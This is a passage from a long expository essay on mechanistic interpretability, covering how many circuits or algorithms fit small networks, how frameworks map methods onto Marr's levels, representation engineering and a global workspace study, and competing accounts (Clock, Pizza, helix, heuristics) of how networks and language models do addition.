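In the other search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate results. They found 159 assignments with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, after leaving out any that were narrower versions of another. Sutter and colleagues could fit many algorithms to a network by using very flexible maps, but here each variable was only on or off and corresponded to a group of neurons.

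Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments in the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The number of interpretations fell as networks were trained to compute more logical operations at once, up to about four, probably because they had less spare capacity.

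The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The XOR network has only 18 connections between neurons, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and some may differ by a single unnecessary part. It also has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so an experimenter has few ways to tell algorithms apart. Two different algorithms passed the same intervention test in one network, which is a more serious result than the totals.

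Méloux and colleagues partly tested whether this happens only in toy networks. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers and did not repeat the search for algorithms, so it is still unclear how often several algorithms would fit a language model. However, they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

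They also consider whether it matters. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will work for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, because using one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an algorithm. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving any part out.

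Another option is to find an experiment for which the remaining candidate algorithms predict different results. Wang and colleagues did this by changing the position of the first "John" separately from the name. If the heads had passed on the name, changing it should have had a large effect. It did not, which ruled out that algorithm even though it would also have reproduced the right answers.

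## How published frameworks sort interpretability methods into Marr's levels

Wang and colleagues' finding about the position of "John" is algorithmic by Marr's criterion, but several published frameworks would classify it as implementational because its units are attention heads. The table compares four frameworks from 2024 and 2025. Population geometry, in the last row, is the arrangement of a network's activation vectors for different inputs, such as the circle formed by the adding network's representations of numbers.

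| Object of study | Vilas and colleagues | *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* | He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Implementational | Algorithmic (representations) | Implementational | Implementational |
| Attention heads | Implementational | Algorithmic (operations) | Implementational | Implementational |
| Circuits | Implementational, and also algorithmic if the study states the steps | Algorithmic (operations) | Implementational | Implementational |
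| Induction heads | Primitive operations, an extra level | Algorithmic (operations) | Implementational | Implementational |
| Features | Implementational | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic | Implementational |
| Population geometry | Implementational | No entry | Algorithmic | Implementational |

### The rules behind the placements

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* sorts studies by what they try to find out. It divides the algorithmic level into representations and operations, which together cover every method it discusses, so none falls under implementation. The size of the units is a separate choice in both halves. Someone who trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, must decide whether to look at single neurons, directions or more complicated patterns. Someone who looks for a circuit must decide whether its smallest parts are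 neurons or attention heads. Of the four frameworks, this one is closest to Marr's own criterion. Its weakness is that a study that sets out to find an algorithm but only locates some heads still counts as algorithmic.

Ku and colleagues match each level to a discipline. Cognitive psychology supplies the methods for the algorithmic level, which use only a model's behaviour, and neuroscience supplies those for the implementational level, which examine the model's internals. As a result, they put two similar findings on different levels. In the first, researchers asked language models to rate the similarity of two musical tones. The ratings fell as the tones moved apart but rose again at an octave. A technique that places similar items close together arranged the tones in a helix, as it does with people's ratings. Ku and colleagues count this finding as algorithmic. In the second, other researchers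 found circles inside networks that process cyclical data, which Ku and colleagues count as implementational. Both findings describe how a model represents something, but the second also shows which activations carry the representation, so it is relevant to both levels.

He et al. classify a description as implementational if it assigns functions to individual parts, such as neurons, heads, weights or layers. Descriptions at their algorithmic level leave out the parts so that researchers can compare a brain with a network. Population geometry is useful for this comparison because two systems with different parts can arrange their activity in the same way.

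Their rule works less well for circuits. They illustrate the algorithmic level with a model that locates the subject of a sentence, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 chooses a name also describes a series of steps, but He and colleagues cite it under implementation, among experiments that intervene on parts of a model. They cite representation engineering, which edits patterns of activity across many neurons, at both levels. They also warn that measurements of geometry alone do not support causal claims. Work in their algorithmic column may therefore not describe the steps of an algorithm.

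A fifth rule follows from Keller and Eisenmann's view that a model's implementation is its computer hardware. Under this rule, weights and activations don't belong to the implementational level, so even a bare list of important attention heads counts as algorithmic, although the list is no more informative than before.

He and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can divide the same finding between levels in different ways. For example, some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, which researchers discovered using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Researchers can describe the network's task as identifying objects and its algorithm as looking for textures. They can also describe the task as recognising objects by texture, which leaves the algorithm to explain how the network compares textures. He and colleagues accept both descriptions. But a network that labels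 the picture "elephant" computes a different function from a person who says "cat", though both are trying to identify objects. The texture bias therefore belongs in the "what" of the computational level, and the shared task in the "why".

### A fourth level for primitive operations

Marr's scheme originally had four levels. In 1976, Marr and Tomaso Poggio included a level between the algorithm and the hardware, at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms", but later versions dropped it. Vilas and colleagues restore it as a level of primitive operations and representations, the basic building blocks of algorithms. Their example is the recall of facts, which the sentence about the Colosseum also illustrates.

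1. At the computational level, the input is a subject ("Colosseum"), a relation ("is in the city of") and a blank. The output is the attribute that makes the three a true fact. The "why" is that people who use a chatbot expect true information.
2. At the algorithmic level, the model raises the scores of attributes linked to the subject, to the relation, and to the two together. It adds up the scores and gives the attribute with the highest total.
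3. The primitive operation is a lookup in a key-value memory. The key detects a pattern in the input, and the value supplies the information that goes with it.
4. At the implementational level, MLPs or attention layers carry out the lookup. In an MLP, a neuron's input weights can act as the key and its output weights as the value.

Suppose "Colosseum" adds 2 to the scores of "Rome", "Italy" and "gladiators", while "is in the city of" adds 1 to "Rome", "Paris" and "London". "Rome" then has the highest score, 3. This algorithm never uses the country to find the capital, so it is an alternative to the one in which a later MLP turns "Italy" into "Rome".

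Vilas and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithmic and primitive levels share much of their vocabulary. Raising the scores of a subject's attributes and looking up a value by its key are both operations on representations, though the lookup is finer-grained. Calling an operation a primitive adds the claim that it is reused. A primitive needs theoretical and experimental support as a building block, and the lookup qualifies because researchers have found it in many models and tasks.

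The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues describe also appear in many models, which is why Vilas and colleagues list work on them as research on primitives. But the copying these heads do is a primitive only in an account of the whole model, because it can itself be broken into steps.

Vilas and colleagues give two conflicting rules for recognising the implementational level. In an appendix, they say that descriptions at this level use the vocabulary of the model's designers, such as "MLP layer" and "attention head". In the main text, they say that the units need not match the architecture and can include circuits and paths through activation space. The cluster of 44 neurons in the adding network is implementational only by the second rule, since the network's designers had no name for it.

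The main text has the better rule, and it also gives a way to choose units, by looking for parts that match the proposed operations. Speech researchers, for example, had long thought that listeners divide the stream of sound into segments. To find out how the brain does this, they used that operation to judge what size of parts to study, and examined rhythms in the activity of large groups of neurons while ignoring the connections between individual ones.

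### Whether neural networks blur the levels

Ku et al. say that neural networks "blur the line" between the algorithmic and implementational levels. He et al. suggest that the two levels may be harder to separate in neural networks than in brains because artificial neurons are simple, whereas biological cells are so complicated that a brain could carry out a given algorithm in many ways.

The adding networks count against a strong version of this claim, since they learned similar algorithms despite having different weights and even different architectures. But the evidence does overlap, because one patching experiment can show both where information is and, with well-chosen inputs, what it represents.

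### Three meanings of "top-down"

Some researchers think interpretability should start at a higher level than neurons and circuits. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which they describe as a "top-down approach to AI transparency".

1. Choose a concept, such as honesty, and write two sets of prompts that differ in it. One set might tell the model to answer truthfully and the other to lie.
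2. Run the model on both sets and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. The result is a direction in activation space.
4. Measure how far new activations point in that direction, or add a multiple of it to the stream to change what the model writes.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, defends this approach with an argument from complex systems.

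1. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak, non-linear connections, and some of their properties appear only at large scale.
2. Scientists understand such systems by studying higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere.
3. Large neural networks are complex systems.
4. Interpretability should therefore start from patterns of activity across many neurons, and neurons and circuits are the wrong units.

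The contrast between top-down and bottom-up combines three choices, which are the direction of inquiry, the size of the unit, and the level of the question, in Marr's sense. The direction is top-down when a researcher starts from a behaviour or concept and looks for the parts responsible, and bottom-up when the researcher starts from the parts and asks what they do.

Existing research mixes these choices. Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour, worked with individual attention heads, and reached conclusions about an algorithm. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder start from a layer's activations with no particular concept in mind, but their units are directions that can involve every neuron in the layer. Representation engineering starts from a concept, uses equally large units, and mostly shows that a direction represents something and affects the output. It can therefore provide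 part of an algorithm, but it does not reveal the steps that produce or use the direction.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* even describes circuit research on real language models as top-down. It claims that, as of 2024, researchers had to specify an algorithm in advance to find a circuit. This claim seems too strong for the work of Wang and colleagues, who chose the behaviour first but then found the circuit by tracing back from the output.

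### What survives of the argument from complexity

The argument gives a good reason not to rely on single neurons. Researchers who look for features in superposition already agree.

Meteorologists ignore molecules, but their forecasts depend on equations that describe, step by step, how large-scale quantities such as pressure, temperature and moisture change one another. Weather forecasting therefore does not show that we can do without mechanisms. The forecasts work because the current values of these quantities are nearly enough to predict their future values. A complex system may not have such quantities, so someone would have to show that a direction such as "honesty" plays a similar part in a language model.

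AI Frontiers also argues that nobody can compress a model with terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to seeking an explanation that is both short and complete. But it applies at least as much to representation engineering, which summarises a concept in one direction. When a circuit is meant to explain only one behaviour, there is less to compress.

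The article also notes that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This shows that a part can matter less than its size suggests, or that other parts can replace it, but not which larger unit explains the behaviour. Researchers discovered GPT-2's backup name movers, heads that take over when other heads are removed, by studying a circuit.

The rest of the article's evidence is the field's track record. A team at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts it found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025. These results are reasons to doubt that the methods were useful for those purposes, but not reasons to prefer large units, since an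 autoencoder's directions already extend across many neurons. The article also lists saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output and do not describe neurons or circuits.

### The case for starting from the parts

Circuit researchers work upwards from small parts mainly because a researcher who starts from a concept may find only what she was looking for. Vilas and colleagues quote Chris Olah of Anthropic, who wants to study models "without a priori theories" and build up to larger abstractions from small parts that researchers already understand. A probe for honesty, for example, may succeed because honesty correlates with something else in the prompts, such as a confident tone. If the model relies on a property that nobody has thought of, nobody will write prompts for it.

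Vilas and colleagues reply that working upwards also involves assumptions, because someone has to choose which parts to examine, which inputs to use and what counts as an interpretation. Working upwards can also fall short. According to He and colleagues, neuroscientists had a complete map of the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but it was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

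The two sides also have different goals. AI Frontiers reports that representation engineering has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and has removed some of their dangerous knowledge, all without a mechanistic account. This may be enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour. The main question is whether the change will last in untested situations, which depends on what later layers do with the altered activations.

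Circuit methods have had the same problem as methods that find directions, because knowing where something is does not always let researchers predict the effect of changing it. Vilas and colleagues describe a study that located factual information in the middle MLPs of a GPT model, but editing those MLPs did not reliably change the facts. They suggest that the researchers may have misjudged what the MLPs do because they had no account of the steps in the computation.

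### A global workspace in a language model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a recent study from Anthropic, does not fit neatly on either side. It starts from global workspace theory, which describes which information in the brain is consciously accessible. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether some of a model's representations have the functions of a workspace, and take no position on whether language models have experiences.

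They look for representations that a model is ready to put into words, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute a matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much the final stream changes when the earlier one changes slightly. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

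Averaging picks out general tendencies. If a direction raises the score of "Rome" by 5 in one of 1,000 prompts and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 0.005. If it raises the score by 0.5 in every prompt, its average effect is 0.5, and "Rome" will rank much higher in the lens.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the last few layers, where the next token replaced them.

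Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding together non-negative multiples of a few of these vectors. Without these restrictions, the vectors may span the whole residual stream, because there are more tokens than dimensions. Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, since a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. For example, take three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and allow only one at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the centre, and the sum of points on two different rays lies on none of the rays. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), accordingly uses the term "subframe".

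The paper's claims about the J-space are of several kinds.

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at once, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space | Representations |
| Coherent content appears after roughly the first third of the layers and gives way to the next token in the last few | Location |
| With the J-space suppressed, the model still writes fluently but struggles with complex reasoning | Localisation |
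| J-lens vectors interact with the model's weights more broadly than other vectors do | Connections |
| Many circuits write to the J-space and read from it | Process |

Only the last claim describes a process, and it has the least direct support. We would expect a shared workspace to interact broadly with the weights, but we cannot tell from this interaction which head wrote "halfway" or which later part used it. Gurnee and colleagues call the result "consistent with" broadcasting and do not claim that the model has the brain's recurrent loops. They observe some competition to enter the J-space, but they do not know whether it resembles the sudden takeover that the theory describes in the brain.

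They also tested the link between what a model can say and how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, which they had not trained it on. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the J-space, and removing these representations largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the model uses the representations when it acts, but the steps between "honest" in the J-space and an honest answer are still unknown.

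This research starts with a theory about the whole system and studies patterns across the entire residual stream, so it matches what AI Frontiers recommended in both direction of inquiry and size of unit. But to look for evidence of broadcasting, Gurnee and colleagues examined how those patterns interact with the model's weights. Tracing one concept from the attention head that writes it to the parts that read it would be circuit research, with J-lens vectors as the units.

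## Disputes over whether networks use the same algorithm

Researchers who agree that they are looking for an algorithm can still disagree about which one a network runs. Some disputes arise because one side describes the procedure at a finer grain than the other. In others, the two sides predict different results for the same experiment. Research on addition has produced both kinds of dispute, first in small networks that add modulo a fixed number and later in language models.

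### The Clock and the Pizza

The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied turns two numbers into angles and adds the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this procedure the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that some follow a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

Both procedures begin by placing each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, as in that network, with $w = 2\pi k/59$ for frequency $k$. The Clock then finds the point at the summed angle:

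$$\big(\cos(w(a+b)),\ \sin(w(a+b))\big).$$

This requires multiplying quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$. The Pizza only averages the two starting points, which gives

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre. The points for all pairs with the same answer lie on the same line, so the network has to compute which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

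For example, on a clock face each hour is 30 degrees further round, and 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both come to 1. The numbers 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees, and the average of their positions is at 15 degrees, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 6 and 7 are at 180 and 210 degrees, and the average of their positions is at 195 degrees, 0.97 of the way out. The two averages are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1, which is 30 degrees, because 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30.

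An MLP can double the angle approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The sum over many neurons that Yip and colleagues analysed doubles the angle more accurately.

The score that each procedure gives a possible answer $c$ at one frequency is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

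The right answer always scores 1 with the Clock, but with the Pizza it scores 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 6 + 7. The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is always at the centre. For example, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same average, although the answers are 10 and 12. A network can make up for this by using several frequencies, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

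### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights are constant. They used three measurements to tell which algorithm each network followed.

- Gradient symmetricity is how similarly an answer's score responds to a small change in the first number's vector and to the same change in the second's. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so the Pizza should give a value near 1. The network with constant attention had 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.
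- Distance irrelevance compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ with how much it varies over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference fixes the score. The network with constant attention had 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.
- In circle isolation, the researchers keep only one of the circles in the embedding layer. The accuracy of the network with constant attention then fell to zero for some values of $a-b$, as the Pizza predicts. The accuracy of the ordinary network did not depend on $a-b$.

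On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The terms of the two formulas overlap, so a good fit to one is weak evidence that a network uses that algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes a better test, which adds the Pizza's terms to the Clock's. This raised the explained variance by 0.19 on artificial Pizza scores but by at most 0.0012 on the study's trained networks, which also had distance irrelevance of at least 0.976. The trained networks' scores clearly did not follow the Pizza formula.

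Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed ordinary attention weights with constant ones. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the algorithm the networks learned changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and the change came at a higher share in wider networks. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the researchers left the others for future work.

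### A template that covers both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows an addition with a large modulus to be split into additions with smaller ones. For example, to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, one can add them modulo 7, which gives 3, and modulo 13, which gives 10. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

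This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar using "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 100 + 50 gives 37. On the circle for frequency 14, the closest numbers to 37 are 29 and 45, followed by 21 and 53. On the circle for frequency 35, they are 79 and 108, followed by 8 and 66. Only 37 is in both sets, so the two frequencies together point to it.

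McCracken and colleagues call the general procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network picks out the neighbourhood of the answer at each of a few frequencies, then adds up the results. The researchers compare this procedure to breadth-first search, which explores a set of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of one point, then all of theirs. Programmers still call it breadth-first search when they store the list of points differently.

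| Grain of the description | Clock | Pizza | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure | Find the answer's neighbourhood at several frequencies and add the votes | The same | Yes |
| One frequency | Multiply to find the summed angle | Average, then double the angle | No |
| Individual neurons | Particular frequencies, phases and weights | Particular frequencies, phases and weights | No, and they differ between two Pizza networks too |

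The two accounts are compatible at the coarsest of these grains. The evidence for the shared template comes from networks with one to four layers and many moduli. The total input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, and replacing the neurons with such waves mostly preserved accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets are exact.

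The template is loose, however, because any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues note in their proof. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds little to finding wave-shaped responses. The template still excludes some ways of adding, such as memorising all 3,481 sums modulo 59 or working through columns of digits.

The paper's appendix describes the template as a computational-level solution in Marr's sense. But a network that had memorised the sums would compute the same function without finding any neighbourhoods or adding any votes. The template does not fit such a network, so it is a coarse algorithmic description of how a network adds.

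### Whether trained networks run the Clock

A later paper with several of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur in practice.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the totals that neurons receive before the non-linear function. If every neuron in a cluster receives $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi)$, each with its own phase $\phi$, all the totals depend on two quantities, $\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wa)+\sin(wb)$. Apart from a factor of two, these are the coordinates of the Pizza's average. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had labelled a Clock and found that two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance in one cluster's totals. The points formed a disc, as in a Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly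 trained networks, those with ordinary and constant attention had almost the same distribution of phases.

This disagreement is about what the attention heads compute, not about granularity. Either they supply the cosine of the sum to the MLP, or they supply an average and the MLP does the remaining computation. There is evidence on both sides. In support of the first view, Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in the output of some attention heads, and Zhong and colleagues found that their ordinary network stayed equally accurate for all differences between the inputs when they kept only one circle. If the network had only the average, it should have failed on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle.

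One possible explanation is that the remaining variance, under 1 per cent, contains what the network needs for the nearly opposite pairs. Researchers could test this by keeping one circle, removing everything outside the two dimensions from the neurons' totals, and checking those pairs again. The network should start to fail on them if it uses the remainder to carry out the Clock, and should be unaffected if it runs the Pizza.

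Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. These networks kept the two angles separate, which gives a torus in four-dimensional space. They count this as the same class of solution because the disc is a flattened torus. Their unifying claim is therefore another coarse description, and it could be right even if some networks run the Clock.

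### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and there are three well-known accounts of how they add.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the circuit responsible for the answers, which consisted mostly of MLPs. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on a measure based on the correct answer's score. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to keep performance high.

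Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by the type of pattern they respond to. When they switched off one type, accuracy on the prompts it should help with fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, more than on other prompts. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each add a little to the right answer's score, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

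Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the residual stream represents a number $a$ roughly as a combination of $a$ itself and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this representation a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

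For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The neighbouring answers, 94 and 96, are only 3.6 degrees away on this circle, but they are on the opposite side from 95 on the circle with period 2. 95 and 195 are at the same point on every circle but at different points on the straight line.

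Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix by patching the fitted helix for one number into a run on another. In the best layer, this raised the score of the answer to the patched sum by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation and 3.09 when they patched in a polynomial fit. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

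Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It describes two parallel pathways, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. Together they determine the answer, because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

| Account | Parts it describes | How the answer arises |
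|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Single neurons | Many neurons each favour a set of answers, and their votes add up |
| Helix | Directions in the residual stream | The network combines two helices into the helix for the sum |
| Parallel pathways | Groups of features | A rough size and an exact last digit together select one number |

### Which accounts can both be true

The bag of heuristics and the helix account seem to contradict each other about GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which both groups of researchers studied, but the same neurons can carry simple rules and also be steps in a computation with helices. A neuron that responds to the helix's circle with period 10 will be most active for sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues' method could classify it as a rule about the answer. A neuron that combines a slower wave with the straight line could respond to a range of answers.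 Kantamneni and Tegmark describe GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and fitted values for these neurons gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real values. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of waves as part of a more complex mechanism.

The parallel pathways could be a coarser description of the same process. The circle with period 10 carries the last digit, while the straight line and the largest circle carry the approximate size. But the evidence comes from different models, which may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect such variation and note that Gemma 2 9B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, must do additional work to combine the digits.

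Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models use the Clock, but their evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from Zhong and colleagues' Pizza. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities, but acknowledge that many low-level solutions are possible, including the Pizza. A more cautious claim would be that the models add by some form of rotation.

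One of the two remaining disagreements is whether the network computes the sum before it starts to choose an answer. If it does, replacing only the period-10 part of the helix for $a+b$ should change the answer's last digit for nearly every pair. In 36 + 59, for example, using that part from a sum ending in 7 should produce 97. If the rules instead map patterns in the two original numbers directly to answers, the replacement should work inconsistently, depending on which rules apply to the pair.

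Another question is whether the network finds the last digit of a sum by rotation or from a stored table of digit pairs. A table has a separate entry for 6 and 9, so damaging that entry should cause errors in 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not in 35 + 59. Damaging a rotation should cause errors in many digit pairs at once. A network could also use both methods.

### What follows from finding many small rules

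A large number of simple rules does not by itself show that a network has no algorithm, although Nikankin and colleagues title their paper *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Each of the adding network's 433 wave-like neurons responds to some input pairs and favours some answers, so a researcher who examined them one at a time would see what looks like a bag of heuristics. The researcher would find the algorithm only by examining how the neurons' phases and frequencies fit together.

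A vote among rules also meets the conditions for an algorithmic account, even if the network does nothing more organised, because researchers can say what the neurons' activations represent and how the network combines them. The rules are not entirely independent, since some neurons supply information to later neurons instead of favouring an answer directly.

Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust procedure that generalises to new problems, such as the column method children learn. Their conclusion is more plausible under that definition, because the models make errors that a column method would not. They found that slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so the errors did not come from having too few relevant rules. The rules together boosted the right answer less on the problems the model got wrong, which is evidence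 of an unreliable procedure. McClamrock's machine, which adds correctly except on enormous numbers, is also an imperfect adder, but it still has a procedure.

### Results from 2026

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contribute to ordinary addition and to questions about hours, months and weekdays. The neurons fall into groups by the period of their waves. The two with a period of 100 matter only for ordinary addition, presumably because sums of months or days are rarely large enough to need them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) locates the 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP and describes them as a general method of addition that the model reuses.

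For "What month is six months after August?", the language model seems to add 8 and 6 in the usual decimal way and then convert 14 into February. A small network trained to add modulo 12 could compute the same function by rotation on a circle of 12 points. The two match at the computational level, but the language model's extra step makes its algorithm different even in a coarse description. Its reuse of the same neurons across different kinds of problems is also evidence against each kind having its own unrelated set of rules, though it does not show how the neurons produce the sum.

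*AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies the errors frontier models make when adding long numbers, without examining the models' internals. It reports that most of the errors are of two kinds. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers. In the other, it gets a borderline carry wrong, by carrying when the digits add up to 9 or failing to carry when they add up to 10. These two kinds make up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

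Borderline carries should be harder than others for a procedure that estimates sizes, as the pathway for the rough size does. They should not be harder for one that handles digits as separate symbols, because it should distinguish 10 from 9 as easily as 16 from 9. The errors therefore fit an approximate method, but we can't tell from them whether that method involves a helix, a bag of rules or something else.

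The errors may also show that one model uses several algorithms. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, assuming that the model uses the same procedure at every length. The formula fit two of the three models tested on addition, but not Gemini Pro. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed series of steps, its accuracy fit the formula too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro normally uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths, in which case the question of which algorithm it uses for addition has no single answer.

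### How finely to distinguish algorithms

Computer scientists have tried to define in general when two programs carry out the same algorithm. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that there is no correct way to group all programs by algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues could vary the amount of attention in the networks that add modulo 59 in steps as small as they liked, and some of the intermediate networks may combine the Clock and the Pizza. This makes it difficult to say where one algorithm ends and the other begins. If a small enough change never turns one algorithm into another, a pure Pizza network and a pure Clock network use the same algorithm, because a long series of small changes connects them. If there is a sharp boundary instead, someone has to choose where to put it.

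Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in a network's output scores, not by the circuit that produces it, because trained networks double the angle in more complicated ways than the simple recipe. Networks with different internal steps therefore count as the same if their scores follow the same pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the shapes of the representations inside the network, so they can count two networks as the same when Zhong and colleagues count them as different.

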